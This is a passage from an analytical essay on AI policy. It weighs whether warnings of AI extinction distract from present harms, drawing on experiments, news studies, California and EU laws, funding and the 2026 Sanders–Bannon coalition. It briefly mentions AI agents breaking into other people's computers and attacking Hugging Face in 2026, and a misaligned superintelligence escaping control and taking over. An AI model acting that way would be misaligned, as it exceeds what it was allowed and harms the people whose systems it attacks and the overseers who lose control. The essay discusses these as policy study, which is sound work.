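| Permanent ban (Sanders and Casar) | Almost none for the first part of the definition, some for the second | Very high |

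The superintelligence premise matters most for measures that stop people from building something, and least for measures that make them check and disclose what they have built. This is partly because checks impose little burden. A legislator needs little evidence of danger to require an incident report, and the 2026 break-ins provide more than enough. A ban gives up whatever good the forbidden system might have done, so it is justified only if the danger is large enough to outweigh that loss.

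The pause is the hardest demand to classify. Sanders could drop every reference to extinction and still argue that an industry whose products keep breaking into other people's computers should stop until someone has written safety rules. Drug companies need approval before they sell a new medicine, and the case for that rule doesn't depend on a risk of extinction. But drug regulators don't usually halt all research on new drugs while they write their rules. If the danger is more incidents like those of 2026, sealing test environments and limiting what agents can reach would deal with much of it with less disruption. The stronger reason to halt development as well is the fear that one of the next systems will do something irreversible.

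That fear doesn't always involve superintelligence. Sanders's office warns that AI could help someone develop a biological weapon that kills tens of millions. A system that was excellent at virology and mediocre at everything else might be enough, and a deadlier virus could threaten humanity's existence. Someone who rejects the superintelligence premise could therefore still believe that AI poses an existential risk and want a strict ban on certain abilities. The second part of the bill's definition might cover some of these systems.

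How much a guardrail relies on the premise is also different from how much harm it would do if the premise were false. If superintelligence turns out to be impossible, a ban that covered only superintelligence would have prohibited nothing and done little harm beyond the expense of enforcing it. A pause at 10²⁵ operations would have delayed real products without protecting anyone from superintelligence. A sceptic might therefore object more to the pause than to the ban, even though the ban is harder to justify without the premise. The bill's first definition weakens this defence of the ban, because it could cover useful systems that are nowhere near superintelligent.

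A sceptic could dispute even the case for audits, arguing that existing laws on hacking and liability for damage are enough and that compulsory audits mainly burden small companies. In a 2023 text quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, OpenAI's leaders gave a different reason for keeping strict rules narrow. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, wanted strong oversight of superintelligence but warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar". On that view, taking superintelligence seriously is a reason to leave weaker systems alone, including the kind of agents that attacked Hugging Face three years later.

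## The objection that extinction talk distracts from present-day harms

The 2023 Nature editorial that Huw Price criticised dismissed the danger of an AI doomsday and argued that talking about one does harm. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build AI, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens calls for regulation. In this account, the image also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate over rules.

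The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American later that year. They pointed to wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as harms AI tools were already causing.

In September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, Lennard (2026) revived the objection in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an article for The Intercept. She called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms, and thought speculating about whether the executives believe their own warnings was a waste of time. She was struck by the timing of the warnings, which came just as people across the political spectrum were uniting against data centres and against AI in classrooms. She also objected to the use of AI in war.

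The Nation describes that use in detail. In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, that the Israeli army had used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. He reported that the army systematically attacked those people at home, usually at night with their families present, and used other automated systems, including one called "Where's Daddy?", to detect when they had gone inside. The army has denied using AI to identify militants.

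An article in The Nation argues that speculation about machines out of control helps people avoid thinking about machines that obey. This is partly an objection to framing, because if disobedience is the danger, a targeting system that does exactly what an army wants looks like a success. Better alignment would do nothing for the families in the houses that system targets. The article also accepts that the researchers' fears are more than fearmongering, and calls for governments to nationalise AI companies.

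Other critics see a deliberate strategy. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the American cigarette companies whose executives met in New York in December 1953. The cigarette companies responded to evidence against their product by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood public debate with possible future risks. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asked whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. Gebru's examples included environmental damage from data centres, which she thinks are not really necessary.

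Talk of extinction could draw attention away from biased hiring software even if no company intended it to, and a company that did intend it could fail.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that governments should put job losses, bias and concentrated computing power first, because none of the developments needed for an AI catastrophe had appeared. The attack on Hugging Face has since weakened that premise a little. But even if present-day harms do deserve more attention than extinction risk, that doesn't show that either has taken attention from the other.

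### The Distraction Argument

Swoboda and colleagues turn the objection into an argument with two premises. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives dominate discussion of AI policy and argue for regulating themselves;
- AI companies steer public debate towards future risks;
- political leaders concentrate their bills on AI that may exist one day.

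The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

The paper examines whether each effect is really happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. The objection is weakest on causes. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction, and it may also explain why people began to worry about extinction. Executives have dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries too, usually by playing risks down. AI companies also respond to present-day harms when their brands suffer. Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which the chief executive called unacceptable.

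Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims behind the distraction argument are "largely unsupported". They accept that some distraction is possible, because a few measures help with only one kind of risk. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data might greatly help people who face discrimination but do little to stop a superintelligence.

That verdict is fair to the argument as they set it out, but critics can make a simpler one. In the magazine Noema in 2023, the AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues argued that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. This version doesn't depend on claims about hype, scheming or self-regulation, but it doesn't establish which topics lose attention. Someone who spends an evening reading about superintelligence might otherwise have read about biased algorithms,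 or watched football. Richards and his colleagues were worried mainly about problems outside AI, such as climate change and nuclear war.

Extinction talk could draw attention away from present-day harms by changing what individuals worry about, what the news covers, what legislators do, and where money and talent go. Researchers have run randomised experiments only on individual concern. The evidence on news and laws consists of counts and case histories, which can show whether present-day harms still get attention, but not how much they would have had without the warnings. For money, it consists of a few grants and budgets, and there is hardly any on talent.

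### Individual concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about present-day harms. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results later.

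Study 1 took place on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans. Study 2 followed on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. In each study, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risk, a second group read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

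Participants then rated possible outcomes in up to three ways. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" was how likely the outcome was within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi asked about likelihood and impact separately in Study 2 because they realised the capability question might mix the two.

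The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating. A change of +0.28 means the headlines raised it by 0.28 points.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
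| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so even if the headlines had no effect, three or four would be expected to produce values below 0.05 by chance. The researchers therefore adjusted the P values upwards to account for the number of tests.

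The headlines raised people's concern about existential risk by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven changes in concern about immediate risks were also increases, although only the one in Study 1 is clearly distinguishable from chance. If warnings crowded out concern about bias and job losses, most of those changes should have been negative.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which is what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the difference is too small to justify dismissing the result. The result is also psychologically plausible, since someone who has just read that AI may kill everyone could see a biased hiring program as less important without thinking it any less likely. In Study 2, the ratings for impact fell while those for likelihood rose.

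The fall didn't recur in Study 3, even though that study was larger. The simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is small and could easily be chance. The studies also differed in ways that might matter. In Study 2, half the participants were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen outcome of each kind. In Study 3, the participants were American and rated every outcome. A repeat with British participants would show whether the fall was due to chance.

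Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and rated the immediate risks as more likely. Even those who had just read the headlines about existential risk gave these ratings. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, which is surprising because existential risks include human extinction. Perhaps they found it hard to sensibly rate the impact of an outcome they didn't believe in.

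These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present-day harms. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of such headlines. The participants read five short items once and answered straight afterwards, over two years before the warnings of September 2026. They could also rate every risk highly, while a voter with one vote or a campaigner with one free evening has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI, which are closer to real choices, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

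The polls of autumn 2026 support the same conclusion. After weeks of headlines about extinction, Americans in the AP-NORC poll still gave high priority to protecting workers, and those in the ABC poll worried more about mass job losses than about extinction. Nobody had asked the same questions in August, so concern about jobs may have slipped a little, but it evidently didn't collapse.

### News coverage

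People can still care about a harm after newspapers stop investigating it. Losing those investigations would matter because reporters have often uncovered such harms, including errors and bias in a computer program that American courts used to predict reoffending.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, give the broadest picture of the coverage. They collected English-language news articles about AI published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to find the articles that described effects of AI and to summarise the negative effects, which produced 47,731 negative effects from 16,312 articles. Societal risks appeared in 50.6 per cent of articles, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 per cent, and existential risks in only 7.24 per cent. Environmental risks were the least common of the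 six categories.

Extinction did not dominate the news in the years studied, even though they include the open letter and the Statement on AI Risk. Environmental risks ranked low, which gives some support to critics who say the harms of data centres are neglected, although opposition to data centres grew a lot after the study ended. The researchers could not read roughly three-quarters of the articles they had selected, because of paywalls and missing pages, and newspapers with paywalls may cover AI differently.

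Extinction stories could also crowd out other coverage for a few weeks without much changing an average taken over almost three years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described such a week in September 2026, when an online panic followed Coxon's post. Counting stories about bias, deepfakes and surveillance before, during and after that week would be a better test of distraction than an average that ends in 2024.

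Coverage also varies with an outlet's politics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets gave misinformation a similar share of their AI coverage (21.6 and 20.8 per cent), but that within another category of risk, right-leaning outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities that could cause mass harm or extinction. If talk of extinction displaces other stories, it may do so much more for some readers than for others.

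Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about existential risk than to their critics. He looked at Google searches before, during and after the wave of extinction coverage in spring 2023. Search interest in algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright was higher afterwards than before. Interest in most of the prominent critics and their organisations held steady or rose, and the critics gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

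He then tried to separate the effect of extinction talk from the general rise of interest in AI, measuring changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much a quantity usually varies. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for AI ethics by 0.1, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group against biased AI, rose by 0.3. For most topics he could not distinguish the effect from zero. The method assumes that nothing else drove the different searches up or down together, which he admits is not true. A strike by screenwriters over AI, for instance, could raise searches for copyright regardless of any talk of extinction. Searches are also only a rough guide to what newspapers print.

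The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has newer evidence from monitoring media reports of harm from AI. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some themes make up a rising share, while the share of others is declining or fluctuating. According to the monitor's website, AI incidents are getting more coverage but make up a smaller share of all AI news than they used to.

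Suppose newspapers publish 100 stories about AI a week, 40 of them about harm. If the total doubles to 200 and stories about harm rise to 60, their number grows by half but their share falls from 40 to 30 per cent. Critics of extinction talk could quote the fall in share, and their opponents could quote the rise in number. Neither figure shows how many of the other 140 stories are about extinction rather than, say, product launches or share prices. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports the claim of the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt that stories about extinction divert attention from discrimination, inequality and environmental damage. But it also cites several studies which found that the industry leads coverage of AI and that critical voices are far from dominating it. If so, stories about harm may lose more space to company announcements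 than to stories about extinction.

### Laws

California's legislature has considered many bills on both catastrophic risks and present-day harms from AI. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Swoboda and colleagues report that he objected that the bill could burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation, and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. In the same season he signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. If fear of superintelligence had crowded out present-day harms, he should have signed SB 1047 and vetoed the bills on fake content.

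The following year was less tidy:

| Bill | Main concern | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophic harm from the largest models | Vetoed |
| Deepfake bills (2024) | Fake election material, sexual images | Signed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Signed |
| SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots and users at risk of suicide | Signed |
| SB 7 (2025) | Automated decisions about workers | Vetoed |

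Newsom's vetoes of SB 1047 and SB 7 suggest that he tends to reject AI bills that look expensive for business, whatever harm they are meant to prevent. SB 7 would have restricted how employers use software to discipline and dismiss people, and Newsom objected that its requirements to notify workers were too broad. SB 53, which he signed, is much milder than SB 1047. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This explanation fits his record better than a preference for catastrophic risk over present-day harms, because SB 243, which addresses present-day harms, also became law in the same season as SB 53.

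Present-day protections have also failed for reasons unrelated to attention. A federal judge struck down two of California's 2024 laws on election deepfakes, one because it restricted free speech and the other because it conflicted with a federal law that protects websites. Swoboda and colleagues credit President Biden's executive order of October 2023 with addressing bias, fraud and lost jobs alongside catastrophic risks. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, ending both kinds of protection.

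Data centres are the clearest case of a present-day harm that kept its political force. The New Republic's *The Data Center Backlash Is a Rare Bright Spot in American Politics* cites a Gallup survey from May 2026 in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their communities and 48 per cent were strongly opposed. Opposition to nuclear power plants never went above 63 per cent in Gallup's long-running survey. In June the president of Utah's state senate, J. Stuart Adams, lost a Republican primary over a planned 40,000-acre data centre complex. Lennard feared that the September warnings would take attention from the movement against data centres, but two months later voters across the country approved most of the local restrictions on their ballots. Although they might have approved more without the warnings, there is no sign that the movement stalled.

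The best evidence for the objection comes from the EU's AI Act. The Act sets rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school, and for some uses in policing and border control. These rules address the kinds of harm that critics of doomsday talk usually name. Most of them were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Someone turned down for a job by a biased program therefore has to wait another 16 months for the Act's full protection. But the European Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, began in August 2026 as planned, so it can already fine the makers of frontier models.

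The distraction hypothesis predicts this outcome, but the reasons for it look mostly administrative. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued that the technical standards were late. A company that sells hiring software needs them to know how to test for bias and how much testing is enough. Many governments had also been slow to appoint the national authorities that would supervise the rules. For general-purpose models, by contrast, independent experts had finished a code of practice in July 2025, and a single office in Brussels supervises a small number of companies. Business pressure also mattered. In the summer of 2025, dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause, but they wanted it for both sets of rules, so lobbying alone doesn't explain why only one was delayed.

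A critic could reply that the code for general-purpose models was ready on time because officials cared more about it. That may be partly true, and comparing the staff and money devoted to each set of rules would help settle it. But European standards bodies were responsible for the late standards, and their task was harder because a test for fairness in hiring has little in common with a test for a medical device. The same amending law also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Legislators preoccupied with superintelligence would have been unlikely to add that ban.

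### Agendas

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, apply the objection to institutions rather than individuals. They argue that a "visibility gap" has opened between the documented harms of AI and the speculative risks that dominate some of the most influential discussions of AI governance. Their main examples, both from 2023, are Britain's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI.

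To show what talk of extinction leaves out, one review of 167 papers on the models behind chatbots and similar systems sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories. The papers covered harms to individuals, society and the natural world, including discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy, the exploitation of workers who prepare training data, and the use of energy and other resources. Many of the harms fall most heavily on marginalised groups, who also have the least say in how companies and governments manage AI.

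These harms can get little time on the political agenda even if everyone still cares about them. Suppose 80 per cent of voters worry about biased algorithms and 20 per cent about extinction, but a summit gives three of its four sessions to extinction. Bias then gets at most a quarter of the ministers' time, though no voter has changed their mind. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments couldn't detect this because they measured only what people think. Freire and colleagues make the same point when they compare the two papers. They say the experiments count against the idea that extinction talk simply distracts individuals, but leave open how it affects institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

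The British summit divided its time much as in that example. Grunewald counted three of its four roundtables on risk as related to existential risk and one as about democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that other international discussions and national laws were better suited to dealing with misinformation, bias and automation. Swoboda and colleagues accept this, comparing the event to a climate summit that concentrates on global warming and leaves air pollution to other meetings. This defence is reasonable as long as the other meetings take place and have some power. But a summit attended by heads of government gives a subject prestige that a working group on algorithmic fairness can't match.

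The review can't settle how large the gap is, because it shows which harms researchers have documented but not how much time officials spent on each before or after the extinction warnings. To measure that, someone would have to go through the agendas and minutes of many meetings from, say, 2020 to 2026. They would also have to find out whether talk of extinction had taken time from discussion of discrimination or had led to extra meetings. The British summit was probably an extra meeting, since concern about bias had never led a prime minister to hold one.

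Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, once believed that talk of existential risk distracted the campaign groups that influence policy. In 2025, responding to Hoes and Gilardi's paper, he wrote that he had been wrong and that neither these groups nor individuals had been distracted. In his view, people concerned with AI safety and people concerned with AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. His change of mind carries some weight because it goes against his own side, but it rests on his judgement rather than on measurement.

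### Money and talent

The grants that Grunewald collected are small, but they grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the wave of extinction warnings, it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on the present effects of AI. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, committed $500 million over five years to an initiative called Humanity AI.

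These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding. They can't show whether the grants would have been even larger if nobody had mentioned extinction, and grantmakers may take years to change their priorities.

It also matters whether the two causes share donors. In *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an opinion piece for Freethink, Weiss-Blatt names the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried as the biggest funders of the movements behind existential-risk campaigns, and holds them responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations. None of the three is known mainly for supporting work on biased algorithms. If Tallinn stopped giving money to groups worried about superintelligence, he might well spend it on something unrelated to AI. So rich donors can make one side of the debate much louder without taking money from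 the other. The louder side may still win more of the attention that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues are concerned about.

The trade-off is more direct with public money, because a government body has one budget. Britain set aside £100 million in 2023 for a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. This is about as close as any government has come to confirming the critics' charge that it puts extinction ahead of present-day harms. But the serious risks on the institute's new list included present-day harms such as fraud and cyberattacks, and it set up a team on criminal misuse whose subjects include AI-generated images of child abuse. The name also changed while the Trump administration was attacking work on bias, so politics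 may explain the choice better than fear of superintelligence does.

Extinction talk seems most likely to distract from present-day harms by drawing researchers away from them, but this is also where there is the least evidence. A donor can support two causes and a newspaper can add pages, but a researcher usually has one job. A computer scientist who spends her career on preventing AI takeover isn't spending it on medical software that works badly for black patients. That is a loss to work on present-day harms if she would otherwise have worked on fairness, but she might have joined a company that makes advertising software. Counting where graduates of the main AI programmes went before and after 2023 would show whether jobs in AI safety grew at the expense of jobs in AI ethics, though only the graduates could say which other jobs they had considered.

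## Positions that reject the choice between present harms and existential risk

Researchers have limited time, but the choice between working on present-day harms and existential risk changes if one can lead to the other. Some writers argue that manipulative or insecure AI systems could help bring about an existential catastrophe without superintelligence. Others argue that people who disagree about which problem matters more can still support the same laws.

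### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the Carnegie Mellon University philosopher Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event with a single cause, such as a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions from ordinary AI systems weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

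A simple calculation shows how small harms could add up. Suppose a country gets through a large cyberattack if any one of four things holds: backup power, the banks, public trust in official information, or help from abroad. If each has a one in ten chance of failing, independently, all four fail in one attack out of 10,000. If AI raises each chance to one in three, they all fail in one out of 81. None of these changes would look like a threat to civilisation by itself. Kasirzadeh also expects failures to reinforce one another, which would make the risk higher than one in 81.

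Her main example takes place in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. The first four developments below happen side by side over many years, and the rest follow in quick succession:

1. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible.
2. Criminals break into household devices and build botnets that can attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
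3. Governments, including democratic ones, expand surveillance, and people start to censor themselves.
4. Automation eliminates nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent come to control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents.
6. Financial markets collapse and riots break out. Distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and failing AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications.
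7. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

No step requires a superintelligence or a machine that seeks power. Each added step makes this exact sequence less likely, though many other sequences could lead to the same outcome. People would also have years to respond to the first four steps. Kasirzadeh offers the scenario as an illustration and gives no probability for it.

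### Whether a collapse counts as existential

A catastrophe is existential only if the damage is permanent, and Kasirzadeh raises the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did.

This reply explains how far a collapse might spread, but not why it would last. The pandemic reached almost every country, but societies recovered from most of the disruption. Interconnection would leave fewer places undamaged and able to help the others, which would slow recovery but need not prevent it. In the 2040 scenario, the most likely causes of permanent damage are the wars at the end, especially if someone uses an engineered pathogen, and a surveillance state that restores order and never gives up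 power.

So the accumulative account can fairly be called existential if it includes a last step of that kind. Without one, it describes a terrible but recoverable disaster. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her view, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", and little of her practical advice depends on which version is right. She recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Those bodies would have to know what to measure, but Kasirzadeh says researchers still need to identify the warning signs of an approaching collapse.

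### Present AI as a risk factor

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) avoid most of the argument about the term "existential risk" by treating current and near-term AI as a potential risk factor, a term they take from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, but need not be a catastrophe itself. War between great powers is the usual example, because it could push countries to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

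They published shortly before ChatGPT appeared, so their examples of existing AI are mostly systems that recommend posts, recognise faces or help attack and defend computer networks. They trace several causal paths from such systems to dangers that researchers already knew about:

| What AI affects | What may follow | Existential risks it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states | An arms race, less safety work, war | Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, misaligned AI |
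| Social media | Polarisation and misinformation | Pandemics, climate change |
| Government surveillance | Regimes that citizens can't remove | Permanent dictatorship |
| The power of technology companies | Lobbying, and political division over regulation | All of them, through weaker political decisions |
| Biology | Malicious design of pathogens | Engineered pandemics |
| Energy use | Carbon emissions | Climate change |

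In the second path, for example, a recommendation system promotes anti-vaccine conspiracy theories because they keep people on the site. Fewer people then get vaccinated, and in a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19, that could decide whether a society survives. In the path through rivalry, countries or companies racing to build better AI may skimp on safety. If they are still doing so when someone builds a superintelligent system that can escape control, the race will have made the decisive catastrophe more likely too.

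Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively judge rivalry between states the most important subject for further research, since it affects five of the six sources of risk they consider. But they warn that any ranking based on counting paths is "speculative at best", because one strong path may matter more than five weak ones.

Their claim is easier to defend than Kasirzadeh's, because nuclear war and engineered pandemics need no new argument to count as existential, but it is less informative. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic that kills everyone, misinformation that raises that risk by a tenth adds 800,000 expected deaths, while misinformation that raises it by a thousandth adds only 8,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Inflation and bad schools can also weaken a country's politics, so being a risk factor is not enough to make something a priority.

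Both accounts also do little for some of the people AI harms today. A man who spends a night in jail because of a face-recognition error has suffered a serious injustice, but it hardly changes humanity's chances of survival. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. If legislators cared about present-day harms only as steps towards extinction, they would work on disinformation and cyberattacks first and leave wrongful arrests until last. Campaigners against biased policing therefore have some reason to be wary of support based on extinction risk.

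### More than two camps

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that opinion on AI doesn't divide neatly into two camps. The stereotypical "Ethics" camp cares about discrimination and inequality, sees their causes as social and considers recent claims about AI overblown. The stereotypical "Alignment" camp cares about extinction, sees the problem as technical and believes those claims. They also find the usual labels misleading. People call bias a "short-term" problem although it will be around for the foreseeable future, and using "safety" only for extinction implies that biased policing is not a matter of safety for the people it affects.

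People also disagree about other questions, including whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic and whether developers should release open models. Their answers often don't match the supposed divide between those who worry about present harms and those who worry about existential risk. Geoffrey Irving gives humanity even odds of survival, yet shares the critics' suspicion that AI companies exaggerate how hard it is for them to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent but support audits. Bristow and colleagues find that both stereotyped groups distrust technology companies, want regulation and worry that design flaws will become harder to reverse.

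These examples show that the two-camp picture has exceptions, but not how many. Bristow and colleagues collect several attempts to map opinion without measuring it, and accept that answers to some of the questions may correlate with the divide. A survey could ask a few hundred AI researchers and campaigners ten such questions and check how well one answer predicts the others. If it predicted most of them, two camps would be a fair summary of opinion.

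Some of the differences are also real and deep. Bristow and colleagues think the main one may be over how likely uncontrollable AI is, which evidence might eventually settle. Another is over values, which more evidence won't settle. People in Alignment tend to want to protect the greatest number, including future generations, while people in Ethics tend to put the worst off first.

### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reason

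Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, think that policy can go ahead without settling the dispute over present harms and existential risk. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people adopt a rule while leaving open why it is right. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies accepted. They recommend such agreements when a problem is urgent and the underlying dispute has no resolution in sight.

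They suggest four areas where this could work: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, protection against disinformation, and protection against surveillance and manipulation. Someone troubled by what the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender and someone who fears an arms race that ends in a loss of control could both vote for the same treaty limiting military AI. Audits and incident reports are also good candidates, since the case for them hardly depends on superintelligence.

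Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement may break down when a question comes up that nobody discussed, and that agreeing too early may cut off a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. An agreement may also be too vague to matter. "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" commits nobody to anything, unlike a certificate that requires three named safety tests. Stix and Maas wrote when few politicians paid attention to the subject, and the idea faced a harder test in 2026.

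### The coalition of 2026

On 15 September, days after Jacob Coxon's public resignation, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people in a Washington ballroom. The Future of Life Institute organised the event, the Pro-Human Assembly, around 33 principles it published in March. These include human control of AI, personal liberty and corporate accountability, according to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, as Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes*.

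The alliance had formed earlier. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and the former national security adviser Susan Rice among the signatories of the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which organised that statement too, donates to Transformer's publisher. By December 2026 Sanders was asking the Senate for a pause, a superintelligence ban and a moratorium on data centres in one speech.

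Many members share a complaint about who has power over AI. Sanders told the assembly that the public has had "virtually no input" into AI, and Bannon said that his side would not give the companies "carte blanche". Bannon also said "We're not doomers", so he evidently thinks people can want limits without expecting extinction. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a free-market conservative writes that he shares Sanders's fears about lost jobs, privacy and unaccountable technology companies.

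A Democrat-allied campaign group has some evidence that voters make the same connection. In *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*, Holzman interviews Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance, whose focus groups in Michigan, Ohio and Iowa were most opposed to data centres intended specifically for AI. Thomas infers that people object both to the buildings and to the lack of choice about the technology. But her group wants Democrats to campaign on this, and Landes, in an account of the November votes, puts more weight on bills and noise.

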